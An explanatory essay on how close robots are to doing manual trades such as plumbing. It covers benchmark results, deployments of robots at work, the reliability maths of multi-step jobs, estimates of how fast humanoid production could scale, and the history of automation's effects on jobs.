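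Success rates also depend on who chooses the tasks. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reported in December 2026 that an older Physical Intelligence model scored 20.5% on MolmoSpaces, a public benchmark, and that a version another company had shrunk to run on a small computer scored 30.8%. These scores aren't directly comparable with π0.7's 60–80%, because both the model and the tasks are different, but they suggest that a robot can score much lower on a test its makers did not set.

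### The Humanoid Olympics

Holson tried to set a test that robot makers had not chosen. In September 2025, disappointed by a robot sports contest, he filmed himself doing 15 chores that he thought robots could not yet do. The chores fell into five groups (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet cleaning), each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. To win a medal, a company had to send him an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot doing the task without human control. The robot could take up to ten times as long as he had.

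He chose tasks that should have been out of reach for robots with simple grippers, cameras and no sense of touch. Spreading peanut butter, for example, takes controlled pressure, and turning a key takes precision. He expected it to be a year or 18 months before robots could do the hardest tasks, and guessed 3–10 years for hanging up a dress shirt.

Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 of Holson's 15 tasks within about three months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* (2026). They used a key, washed a greasy pan, made a peanut butter sandwich and picked up mock dog mess with a bag. Training for most tasks took less than nine hours of recorded demonstrations. The robots have no force sensors, which surprised Holson. Instead, a wrist camera records how the rubber fingertips and the object bend, and the model uses this to infer how hard the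 robot is pressing.

This is the best evidence so far against Brooks's view that robots cannot learn dexterity without a sense of touch. Ordinary cameras were enough for several jobs that seemed to need touch. But the robots succeeded only 52% of the time on average, and a medal requires just one good video. Holson also warns that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

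Some of the failures came from the robot's body. Physical Intelligence did not attempt the dress shirt because its robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. The gripper also could not peel an orange, so the company gave the robot a tool, which broke the rules. A few months later, in April 2026, a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era peeled one without tools, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Xingdong Era also beat Physical Intelligence's times for unlocking a door and turning a sock inside out.

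Holson then set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, including catching an egg, hammering a nail flush with the wood, opening a granola bar, putting a cover on a duvet and getting into a car. Several need speed or strength, which most of the first set did not. He describes current robots as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". Nobody appears to have won a medal for the new tasks yet.

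At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, humanoids broke sprinting records but struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026). One humanoid hit a barrier at the end of the 100 metres and caught fire. Running fast on a flat track is little evidence that a robot can do plumbing, and a robot that cannot drive a nail is not ready to work on a building site.

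Holson, who has built robots for years, used to think useful home robots were at least 15 years away. He now says at least six years, which is a minimum rather than his best guess.

### Robots that earn money

Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, would judge humanoids by whether they can work unaided for hours in real workplaces and produce something worth paying for, according to OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). By that standard, general-purpose robots are at a very early stage.

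In early 2026 a Physical Intelligence model controlled a laundry-folding robot at a dry cleaner's and an order-packing robot in a warehouse. The laundry robot worked without human help 92% of the time, and the packing robot handled 165 items an hour, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). When a packing robot gets stuck, a remote worker takes over. The company that runs these robots told Physical Intelligence that its remote team was less tired with the newer model.

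Robots like these could replace many workers without being fully autonomous. If each robot needs help 8% of the time, and no two ever need it at once, one person could look after about 12 of them. In practice, some robots would need help at the same time, so the number would be lower. Because that person would work remotely, even the remaining human work could be done from anywhere.

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes newer uses, including a wheel loader in Utah that loads material into a lorry on a commercial job with nobody in the cab. Another customer spent four days training a robot to smooth the edges of parts for robots of the same type. The company also admits that applications in construction, surgery and warehouse work would each need a whole company to develop them. In October 2026 investors were discussing valuing Physical Intelligence at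 about $20 billion, though Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026) reported that it had not yet earned anything.

Humanoids are at an earlier stage. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid called Apollo 2 has been picking metal brackets out of bins and arranging them in the order the production line needs. One Google DeepMind model keeps track of the job while another controls the arms and hands. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes the trial as a proof of concept with a success rate of 96%, but says the companies did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. If 96% is the rate for each bracket, a robot that picked 1,000 a day would get 40 wrong, and someone would have to find them.

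The machines that already do a lot of paid work are much more specialised. Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses, and some now move among the staff instead of staying behind fences. Komatsu and Caterpillar sell driverless lorries for mines. Built Robotics makes excavators and pile drivers that work without an operator. In ports, automated cranes stack containers.

Nearly all of these machines dig, lift or carry, and none needs fingers. Their owners also control the site, so they can clear a route or keep people away. Physical automation can therefore be profitable on a huge scale before anyone builds a good robot hand, which supports Lee's prediction that specialised machines will do most of the work and people will do the rest.

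### Waymo's long road

Driverless taxis are the clearest example of a robot that seemed nearly ready for years and then spread quickly. Waymo, then a Google project, was testing cars on public roads in 2009. It opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, but Holson could not buy a ride until 2024. Getting from a working prototype to a product therefore took 11 to 15 years, depending on where the customer lived.

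Most of that time went into handling rare situations. In his debate with Cotra, Lee recalled that about ten years ago, Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly. People tried to extrapolate to 99.99%, which meant a hundredth as many errors, but it proved very hard to predict how long that would take.

Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. A robot can therefore become much safer than people at a difficult physical task, though this took far longer than many expected.

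Unusual situations still cause trouble for driverless cars. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after several of the company's cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reported that one still had no fix.

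A robot plumber might take less time to develop than Waymo's self-driving cars did. A slow robot arm can usually stop and call for help, while a car at 65 miles an hour has to respond safely at once. Today's robot companies also start with AI models that did not exist when Waymo's project began in 2009. But Waymo's cars only had to drive, and the company maps each city before opening there. A robot plumber would need hundreds of skills and would have to work in bathrooms where the inside of the walls has not been mapped.

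### Pipes, cables and wire harnesses

Machines already do parts of plumbers' and electricians' work, mainly in factories and on open ground, but they cannot do a whole repair in an existing building.

| Part of the work | What machines do now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Laying buried pipes | Dig trenches and weld joints in plastic pipe | Put the pipes in place and line them up |
| Preparing cables | Cut, strip, crimp, splice and tape wires in factories | Arrange the wires into a bundle and run it through a building |
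| Fastening parts | Drive screws and detect a crossed thread from the resistance | Feed in the parts and hold them in position |
| Fitting out a new building | Help build power rooms in factories, ready to install | Connect the finished unit on site |
| Repairing an old building | Very little of the hands-on work | Reach the fault, free stuck parts and work where they cannot see |

In the trades, machines tend to do the skilled step of a task, such as making a weld or tightening a screw, while people do the handling, such as fetching the part, turning it the right way and holding it still. Handling is easy to learn, so an employer can hire almost anyone to do it, and there has been little reason to build an expensive machine instead.

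Work that seems suited to robots can stay largely manual for a long time. One example is making wire harnesses, the bundles of cables in cars. This should suit a robot better than most electrical work because it happens indoors, on a bench, in good light. But Trommnau and colleagues found in 2019 that people still did most of the assembly, and no machine can yet lay out a harness from end to end.

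Cables are hard for robots to handle partly because they have no fixed shape. When a robot moves one end of a metal bracket, the rest moves with it, but when it moves one end of a cable, the rest may twist, sag or catch on something. Wiring harnesses also come in so many versions that two in a row are seldom the same, so a factory cannot repeat one programmed movement thousands of times. Laboratory robots are only beginning to press single wires into clamps.

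The other reason is that carmakers can buy harnesses from places where wages are low, and fixed machinery has not been able to compete on price. The job may survive only because nobody has built a robot that is flexible enough and costs less than low-wage workers, not because robots could never do it. An electrician earns much more than a harness worker, so a robot that could do both jobs would probably be worth using on building sites first.

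An electrician's cables are harder to handle, though, because the electrician may have to push one through a wall without seeing the other end, and feel whether it has snagged. The wrist cameras that worked well for peanut butter would show a robot only the outside of the wall. A pipe joint behind a cabinet would be hidden from them too. Holson's Olympics show that robots can do without touch where they can see what they are doing, but Brooks's argument still applies to the many repairs where they cannot.

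Robots are getting better at handling floppy materials in open space. DeepMind's latest tests included tying a bow on a gift box, and several companies' robots can fold laundry. Mistakes matter less with fabric than with wiring, however, because a crooked fold does little harm and a loose wire can start a fire.

### A job with twenty steps

Even a small repair can fail in many places. Suppose that replacing a leaking valve takes 20 steps, from turning off the water to checking for drips, and that a robot does each step correctly 99% of the time. The chance that it gets all of them right is

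$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

so nearly one job in five would go wrong. Small differences in the success rate of each step make a big difference to the whole job:

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 96% | 44% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

To complete 99% of its jobs, the robot would have to succeed at each step about 99.95% of the time. If it started at 90%, its failure rate would have to halve seven or eight times. Amin and colleagues roughly halved the failure rate on some of their hardest tasks by letting the robots practise. Nobody knows how long the later halvings would take. Holson says each advance towards working in unfamiliar conditions seems to need about ten times as much data.

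The calculation understates the success rate of robots that can correct their own mistakes. If the robot noticed and fixed half of its errors, a 99% success rate at each step would become 99.5%, and it would complete 90% of its jobs. People also drop screws and cut pipes too short, but they usually notice and try again. Jonathan Roberts, a professor of robotics at Queensland University of Technology, thinks the hardest part for robots is recognising that something has gone wrong and then working out what to do.

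The harm a mistake does matters as much as how often it happens. A laundry robot that fails on one shirt in ten can leave that shirt for a person to fold. If a robot plumber left one joint in a hundred loose, it might flood the flat below a week later. Customers might accept a laundry robot that succeeds 90% of the time but refuse a robot plumber that succeeds 99% of the time. This is a reason to expect robots to spread through laundries and warehouses well before they do much plumbing, even if plumbing is no harder for robot hands.

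### Tests that would settle the argument

Lee and Cotra disagree partly because most published results come from tasks that the developers chose. A better test would be to send a robot to a hundred bathrooms that neither it nor its makers had seen, each with a different fault. The testers would count every attempt, time the work, and check for leaks a month later. If robots fixed 20 of the faults one year and 80 two years later, it would be hard to believe that plumbing would take decades to automate. If they fixed nearly all the taps but none of the joints behind cabinets, Brooks would look right about touch.

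The testers should also ask experienced operators to control the same robots remotely, to separate the limits of the AI from those of the robot's body. The shirt-folding experiment did this, but only for one easy task. Nobody has published a similar comparison for a plumbing repair or work inside a wall.

The most useful figures for robots already in use would be how many hours they work before a person has to step in, how long they last before needing repairs, and what each finished job costs. These would show whether Lee is right to worry about worn-out elbows, which a short demonstration cannot. Companies have this information but seldom publish it. Mercedes-Benz and its partners could make their 96% much more informative by adding the number of brackets and the speed of the line.

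Another useful thing to track is how much teaching a robot needs for each new job. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence needed up to about nine hours of demonstrations for most of Holson's tasks, and by April 2026 it could teach a robot some kitchen tasks by talking it through them. Robots could move into new trades very quickly if spoken instructions soon work for soldering a pipe or wiring a socket, but they will take over trades one at a time if each still needs its own company and years of recordings.

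The US standards agency NIST and others plan to present a set of independent tests for humanoid robots at a robotics conference in California on 6–9 December 2026. The tests will be most useful if the organisers repeat them every year and publish the failures.

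## How fast robots could be built once they work

Suppose that at the end of 2027 a robot passes the hundred-bathroom test and can repair pipes as well and as cheaply as a plumber. Almost every plumber would still have a job at first, because only a few such robots would exist. How long those jobs lasted would depend on how fast factories could build more robots and how many the work required.

### What factories make now

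Denain and Rivière estimate that makers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that yearly output had been doubling every six months. They don't expect that pace to last, because output started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Production of more established kinds of robot grows much more slowly. Makers build about 570,000 robot arms a year, and that number takes around eight years to double.

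Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots companies built in 2026. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide counts of 19,100 from one research firm and more than 22,000 from another, Counterpoint Research. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry group counted more than 40,000 from China alone, but the group didn't disclose its method. Counts can also vary with the definition. In 2025, Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and recorded 5,215 as sold.

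Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches it, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000, more than three times Epoch AI's figure for 2025. But most of the recent growth came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops, so it is weak evidence of demand for robots that do manual work. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, concludes that Chinese makers have shown they can build humanoids in quantity, and now have to show that the robots are reliable and cheap enough to be worth building.

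Tesla may also have a factory ready before it has a robot to sell. Its line in Fremont, California, is meant to reach a million humanoids a year, according to *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (EconoTimes, 2026). Its nearer goal is 1,000 a week, about 5% of that rate, according to *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up* (Schurman, 2026). But Tesla has delayed deliveries to customers until late 2027 because of problems with hands, durability and AI, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). If companies build factories before the robots work, manufacturing will add less delay once they do.

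### Factories and gearboxes

Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They expect manufacturers to be building about 200,000 humanoids a year at that point. Based on Counterpoint's figures for the latest quarter, output would have to double about every ten months to reach that rate. It has been growing faster than that.

Mass-producing robots would first require new or converted factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars, and Denain and Rivière think 6–9 months is realistic for a new plant in China if funding is unlimited. A new plant in most Western countries takes two years or more, though a company could convert an existing car factory in 6–10 months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the world would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with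 40,000 people to build them and 40,000–120,000 to run them.

The estimate of 20 factories is uncertain. It is based on a plant run by Agility Robotics and assumes the plant will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year, though it currently makes only 150–500 a year. But the estimate is a reasonable guess for a mature industry, because car factories produce about as many vehicles per square foot as it assumes for humanoids.

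The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes called reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy arm. A humanoid needs 20–40 reducers. The world makes about 3 million of one important type a year. Each humanoid in Epoch AI's parts list uses six of these, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else buys any, and the supply of another type sets the same limit.

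That limit should rise, because reducers don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms that chips do, and Chinese firms are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 anyway, and think it could grow 10–30 times if demand for robots took off. Other parts would then become scarce. Today's production of torque sensors, for example, would supply only 1.25 million humanoids a year, although public data on these parts is poor and the true number is probably higher.

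Building robots with hands dexterous enough for plumbing would make the shortage worse. The humanoid in the parts list is fairly cheap and doesn't have very dexterous hands, whereas the current version of Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators (motors or other devices that produce movement) in each hand. If most makers copied that design, each robot might need three times as many reducers, and today's supply would be enough for fewer than 170,000 robots a year. Warehouse robots can work without such hands, so they could be built in large numbers sooner.

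### What wartime production suggests

Wars show how fast factories can expand when buyers will take everything they make. American production of fighter planes grew by 25% a year before the Second World War and nearly tripled every year during it. The annual growth of tank production rose from a factor of about 2.6 to 4.5. The war in Ukraine had a smaller effect on worldwide output of small piloted drones, raising its annual growth from 11% to 32%.

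In the cases most like robotics, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Applying the same multiplier to humanoids for three years would bring production to 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière lower this range after looking at factories and parts, because makers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. They think 1.5–3 million a year is clearly achievable, 5–10 million is plausible, and anything above 15 million would take unusual luck.

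The comparison with wartime could be wrong in either direction. Robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to investors than tanks were, but governments at war could order car companies to change what they made. Even with huge public spending, the American synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing. The estimates also assume that human engineers and factory workers do everything, without robots to help build robots or AI that plans better than people.

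### Counting robots and workers

The estimates for 2030 are yearly rates that production might reach by December. To be generous, suppose makers build 10 million humanoids during 2030 as a whole, and that yearly production then doubles every year. By the end of 2035 they will have built, in millions,

$$10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 + 320 = 630$$

If production doubles every two years instead, the total is about 170 million.

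The figures here use 2 billion workers as a round number, because Denain and Rivière say only that billions of people do physical work. A robot that worked three shifts a day at human speed would do the work of three people. At that rate, 630 million robots could replace nearly all 2 billion workers, and 170 million could replace about a quarter of them. If the robots worked three shifts at a third of human speed, each would replace only one person, and 630 million would replace less than a third of the workers.

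If each robot lasted three years before breaking, about 560 million of the 630 million would still be working at the end of 2035, because makers would have built most of them recently. Breakdowns matter more once production growth slows, since keeping 560 million robots working would take almost 190 million new ones every year.

The next table shows when there would be enough working robots to do the jobs of a billion people, half of the assumed total, if robots last three years. It includes a slower start of 2 million robots in 2030, which is within the range that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable.

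| Humanoids built in 2030 | Yearly production doubles | If each replaces three people | If each replaces one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Every year | 2035 | 2036 |
| 10 million | Every two years | 2038 | 2041 |
| 2 million | Every year | 2037 | 2039 |
| 2 million | Every two years | 2043 | 2046 |

All of these dates assume that a capable robot exists at the end of 2027, so manufacturing adds 8 to 19 years. The dates depend most on how long production takes to double. Starting with a fifth as many robots delays them by two to five years, and doubling every two years instead of every year delays them by three to seven.

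The table counts only humanoids, although excavators, robot arms and other specialised machines would do some of the work. It also assumes that production can keep doubling until makers are building hundreds of millions of robots a year. That depends on how fast the mines, power stations and factories that supply the robot makers could grow.

### How Binder gets a doubling every year

Binder tries to estimate how fast robots could be built with the same input-output tables that he used to work out which jobs machines would have to take over. The method is easier to see in a tiny economy of 100 machines that make only steel and more machines. In a year, each machine can either produce one unit of steel or turn one unit of steel into a new machine. The economy grows fastest with 50 machines on steel and 50 on assembly, which gives 50 new machines and growth of 50% a year. With 80 on steel and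 20 on assembly, there would be only 20 new machines and 60 units of unused steel.

Binder solved the same kind of problem for 402 American industries, using tables for 2017 that show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining it takes to smelt aluminium. Companion tables show what equipment and buildings each industry owns. He replaced the workers with robots and chips, assumed that the economy reinvested everything it made, and found the mix of industries that would grow fastest. In this model, the economy's physical output doubled about once a year. Allowing for the time it takes to build things, it still doubled in well under two years.

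Economies grow much more slowly now because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output.

Robots and chips make up so little of this automated economy that making them ten times as expensive barely slows its growth. Construction, metals and power matter much more. Gearboxes could therefore limit production for the first few years without much affecting how fast an automated economy could grow in the long run.

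Wassily Leontief, who developed input-output analysis, used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of per cent. That is good evidence that input-output tables describe real supply chains. But Leontief was predicting an economy much like the one he had measured, while Binder is applying the tables to an economy with no workers and hardly any consumer goods.

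He also assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017. He thinks this makes his estimate of growth too low, because engineers designed those methods around human workers and would find better ones for robots. Growth would slow when cheap oil ran out, after the economy had grown several times larger. At today's costs, replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

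### Why the first doubling takes longer

A real economy would start with the wrong mix of machines. Suppose that 80 of the 100 machines in the tiny economy can only make shoes, and people still want the shoes. The other 20 can grow in number by half every year, to 30, then 45, then about 68. The total takes almost four and a half years to reach 200 machines. It then reaches 400 in less than two and a half more years, because most of the machines can now make other machines.

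Binder's simulation of the change, which groups the economy into 71 industries, shows a similar pattern. Electricity generation grows slowly because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of expensive equipment. It takes about four years to double, then two more to double again. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, which is consistent with the upper part of Epoch AI's range.

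At first, yearly doubling is more plausible for robots than for the whole economy, because investors could divert steel and machine tools from other uses. Once makers were building hundreds of millions of robots a year, there would be less to divert, and robot production would depend more on how fast the rest of the economy was growing.

### Two rougher estimates

In a note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar also arrive at about a year for the world's stock of robots to double once AI could control them as well as people control their bodies. The most recent doubling took six years.

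Their first method asks how long it takes equipment to produce its own value in new equipment:

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\text{value of the equipment}}{\text{value it produces in a year}}$$

The note puts American manufacturing output in 2022 at $2.6 billion and the sector's physical capital at $5.4 billion. Both figures must be in trillions, since $2.6 billion would be only about $200 for each of the roughly 13 million people who work in American factories. The mistake doesn't affect the answer, because dividing capital by output gives about two years either way. A summary table also prints the fraction upside down, but the calculation uses it correctly.

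Davidson and Hadshar then shorten the two years to one or less. They think running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of robot labour, and that excellent management by AI could make production two to four times faster. That last number is a guess, and most of the reduction comes from it. The method also covers only factories, although a growing robot population would need new power stations too, which take more equipment than factories for each dollar of output.

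The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a robot would work three shifts and be twice as productive as the average worker, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They raise this estimate to one or two years because robots would need new factories, which would be extremely expensive to build in a few weeks. They then lower it to about a year because AI would do the design and office work that people are paid for now.

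Davidson and Hadshar trust their second method less than their first, and their note isn't entirely consistent about the doubling time. In the main text they say it might be about a year, but at the end of the appendix they expect "a few years". The agreement with Binder is also weaker support than it seems, since they thank him for suggesting their first method.

A doubling time of two years is easier to defend with past examples. Davidson and Hadshar point to solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have doubled about every two years with human workers making them. They also expect robots to get cheaper as makers gain experience, so that the robot population grows twice as fast after its first one to five doublings. If so, the later dates in the table would move earlier.

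### Permission, old buildings, energy and money

None of these calculations accounts for customers or governments refusing robots. Binder accepts that regulation would slow the spread of robots, but thinks competition would stop any ban from holding everywhere. If one American state banned automated factories, another could build them and collect the profits, and the same would be true of countries.

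A company can avoid local opposition by building its robot factory where the government and neighbours welcome it, but a robot plumber has to work where the leak is. A country that banned robots from private homes could therefore protect its own plumbers for as long as voters put up with higher plumbing prices, even if it had no influence on robot production abroad. Local opposition could also delay mines and power lines, because companies have less choice about where to put them.

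Binder calls a few years' delay from slow adoption a rounding error, since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for estimating when an automated economy will exist, but a few extra years of work matter a lot to someone deciding whether to train as a plumber.

The table counts all robots as interchangeable. If the robots could work only in warehouses and new houses, building more of them would not replace the plumbers who repair bathrooms in old buildings.

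Powering the robots themselves looks like less of an obstacle. If each used a kilowatt around the clock, 630 million would need about 5,500 terawatt-hours a year, a little under a fifth of the electricity the world generates now. The AI controlling them and the factories making them would need electricity on top of that. Binder's figure of four years for the first doubling of electricity supply suggests that it could keep up, but only if companies quickly got permission to build power stations and grid connections.

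Funding could be harder to find than Binder's figures imply. He calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour. Today's full-size humanoids cost more. Liao reports that the Chinese maker UBTECH earned about 820 million yuan in 2025 from 1,079 of them and related services, or roughly $114,000 per robot. At that price, a robot would take 23 weeks to pay for itself, or well over a year if it worked at a third of human speed.

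Many of the world's manual workers also earn far less than $30 an hour. If a $30,000 robot replaced someone who costs $2 an hour, it would have to work for 15,000 hours, or 1.7 years without stopping, to recover its price. At a third of human speed it would need more than five years, so a robot that lasted three years would never pay for itself. Robots could take over most manual work in rich countries and still be a bad investment in poor ones until they became much cheaper or faster.

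Investors might also be reluctant to fund more factories near the end of the buildout. In the fastest case, makers would build 320 million robots in 2035, which would cost $9.6 trillion at $30,000 each. They would need around 640 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Once robots had filled most of the jobs they could do profitably, those factories would be making only replacements, and if the robots were durable, many of the factories would sit idle. American weapons factories had the same problem in 1945, when production fell sharply as soon as the war ended.

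### How many years manufacturing adds

If good robots arrived at the end of 2027, a reasonable central guess is that it would take around a dozen years before they could do most of the world's manual work. It could take eight or nine years if production started high and doubled every year, or nearly 20 if it started low and doubled every two years. Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years is therefore sensible for the world as a whole. Poor robots, low wages or bans could lengthen the delay.

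The delay would be shorter if good robots arrived later. By 2035 the industry might already be making a million mediocre humanoids a year instead of 200,000, with the factories and suppliers that requires. Starting from a million would save more than two doublings of production, or two to five years.

Rich countries would also have enough robots sooner than the world as a whole. By Dingel and Neiman's figures, about 100 million Americans have jobs they can't do from home. If each robot replaced three people, about 17 million robots could do half of that work. If the United States bought a quarter of the world's robots, it could have that many by 2032 in the fastest case and 2038 in the slowest. That is a delay of 5–11 years, so an American apprentice could have less time than the worldwide figure suggests.

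Replacing the people who keep AI running would take even fewer robots. Cotra guesses that there are tens of millions of these workers. If there are 30 million and each robot can do the work of three people, 10 million robots would be enough, and the world could have that many between 2030 and 2033. The robots would have to be suited to the work and located where it is done, and someone would have to choose to use them for it instead of selling them to warehouses. But if manufacturing were the only limit, AI could become self-sufficient just three to six years after robots work, while most of the world's manual workers still had jobs.

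## What past automation did to jobs

Building enough robots might take a dozen or so years, which would give people time to look for other jobs if other jobs existed. Optimists usually argue that they would, because machines have been taking over work for more than two centuries and new work has always appeared. That has been roughly true so far for the American workforce as a whole. It was much less true for many of the people whose jobs disappeared, and no new work appeared for horses after machines replaced them.

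### Leaving the farm

Farming employed about 41% of American workers in 1900, 21.5% in 1930, 4% in 1970 and 1.9% in 2000. Over the century, almost two-fifths of the workforce moved from farming to other work.

Workers moved out of farming slowly enough for families to adjust. Between 1900 and 1930, farming's share of the workforce fell by about 2% a year. If people work for 40 years, about 2.5% of them retire each year, so farming could have shrunk that fast without any farmers leaving early, as long as enough of their children chose other jobs. From 1945 to 1970 the share fell by more than 5% a year, which is too fast for retirement alone to explain. Even then the change took a generation, whereas some forecasters expect AI to be able to do all white-collar work within a few years.

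The effects of mechanisation also depended on who owned the machines. In a 1982 article, the economist Wassily Leontief described a prosperous Iowa farm family for whom mechanisation had been almost painless. They worked far fewer hours than the family had 50 years earlier, and the income from their machinery more than made up for any fall in what their labour earned. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out that this example omits the roughly 90% of the family's neighbours who had left farming altogether.

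New jobs did not replace all the old work either. There were enough jobs partly because each one took fewer hours. The average factory week fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, while children also spent longer at school (Leontief, 1979, *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*). If the week had stayed at 67 hours, employers could have got the same labour from about 37% fewer people. The week then stopped shrinking, and in 1977 it was still 41.8 hours.

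### Where new job titles come from

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) estimate in *New Frontiers* that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that the US census had added since 1940. The share was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers.

Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and clerks look up each answer in an index of about 35,000 titles. When several answers fit nothing in the index, managers decide whether to add a title. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions and discarded additions that only reworded an existing title, such as "software applications developer" when "software developer" was already listed. The additions they kept include airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counselor in 1970, and both wind turbine technician and sommelier in 2010. Sommeliers existed long before 2010, but there were too few of them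 to be listed. Other additions are new specialities in an old trade, such as solar photovoltaic electrician, added in 2018.

The 60% is an estimate, because the Census Bureau does not record how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that if a third of an occupation's titles were new, a third of its workers had new titles. They checked this against the full 1940 census. Occupations with a larger share of new titles had more workers in those titles, but the number rose less steeply than the assumption implies, so 60% may be somewhat too high. Their method also cannot measure how many jobs disappeared, because the Bureau does not systematically remove titles that are no longer used.

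Autor and colleagues then asked what causes new job titles to appear. They compared the text of US patents issued since 1920 with descriptions of what workers in each occupation produce and what tasks they do. They counted patents that resembled what the workers produce as augmentation. One example is a 1999 method for strengthening fingernails, which gave nail technicians something new to sell. They counted patents that resembled the workers' tasks, such as a 1976 machine for processing mail, as automation. Augmentation led to new titles and more employment in an occupation, while automation led to less employment and no new titles.

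Many occupations experienced automation and augmentation at once, which is why automation and new work seem to go together. Autor and colleagues also found signs that automation has destroyed more demand for labour since 1980 than before, while augmentation has not created more. They warn that their measures are too crude to settle this.

Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices, at middling pay. Since then, new work for graduates has mostly been in the professions, while new work for people without a degree has mostly been in low-paid personal and health services.

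All of this happened while each machine could do only the job it was designed for. A mail-sorting machine couldn't learn to do nails, so a new occupation was safe until somebody invented a machine to do it. An AI that can learn most office tasks might learn a new office job almost as soon as people thought of it. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the index in 2000, and AI companies are now automating that job faster than most others. Counting titles shows how quickly people have invented jobs, but not how long a new job would last once machines could learn it. New physical specialities, such as solar electrician, should last longer while robots remain clumsy.

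### Cash machines, then phones

Bank tellers are the usual example of workers who kept their jobs despite a machine built to replace them. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) reports, using numbers collected by the economist James Bessen, that the number of tellers in the United States held steady and even rose slightly as cash machines spread across the country.

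Bessen's explanation is that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Finch Capital's *Innovative technology is displacing workers to new jobs rather than replacing them* gives his figures. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches grew by 43%. Multiplying the two gives

$$\frac{13}{20} \times 1.43 \approx 0.93$$

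so cities would have ended up with about 7% fewer tellers. New branches made up for most of the loss, but the slight national rise must have come from other places or other years. Cash machines do not deserve all the credit for the new branches either, since a 1994 federal law made it much easier for banks to open them across state lines.

Teller employment in the United States began to fall around 2010. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* finds that it has since dropped by nearly 30%, to a little over 340,000, and attributes this to digital banking, mobile apps and automation. According to Richmond Fed (2025), the country had more than 90,000 bank branches at the peak and has since lost roughly 20,000. That is a fall of about 22%, so most of the lost teller jobs probably went with the branches that closed. eSkill's *Bank teller hiring in 2026* quotes an official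 projection of a further 13% fall in teller employment by 2035. Finch Capital says that branches and retail banking staff in northern Europe have fallen by 30–50%, so bank jobs did not hold up everywhere as they had in the United States before 2010.

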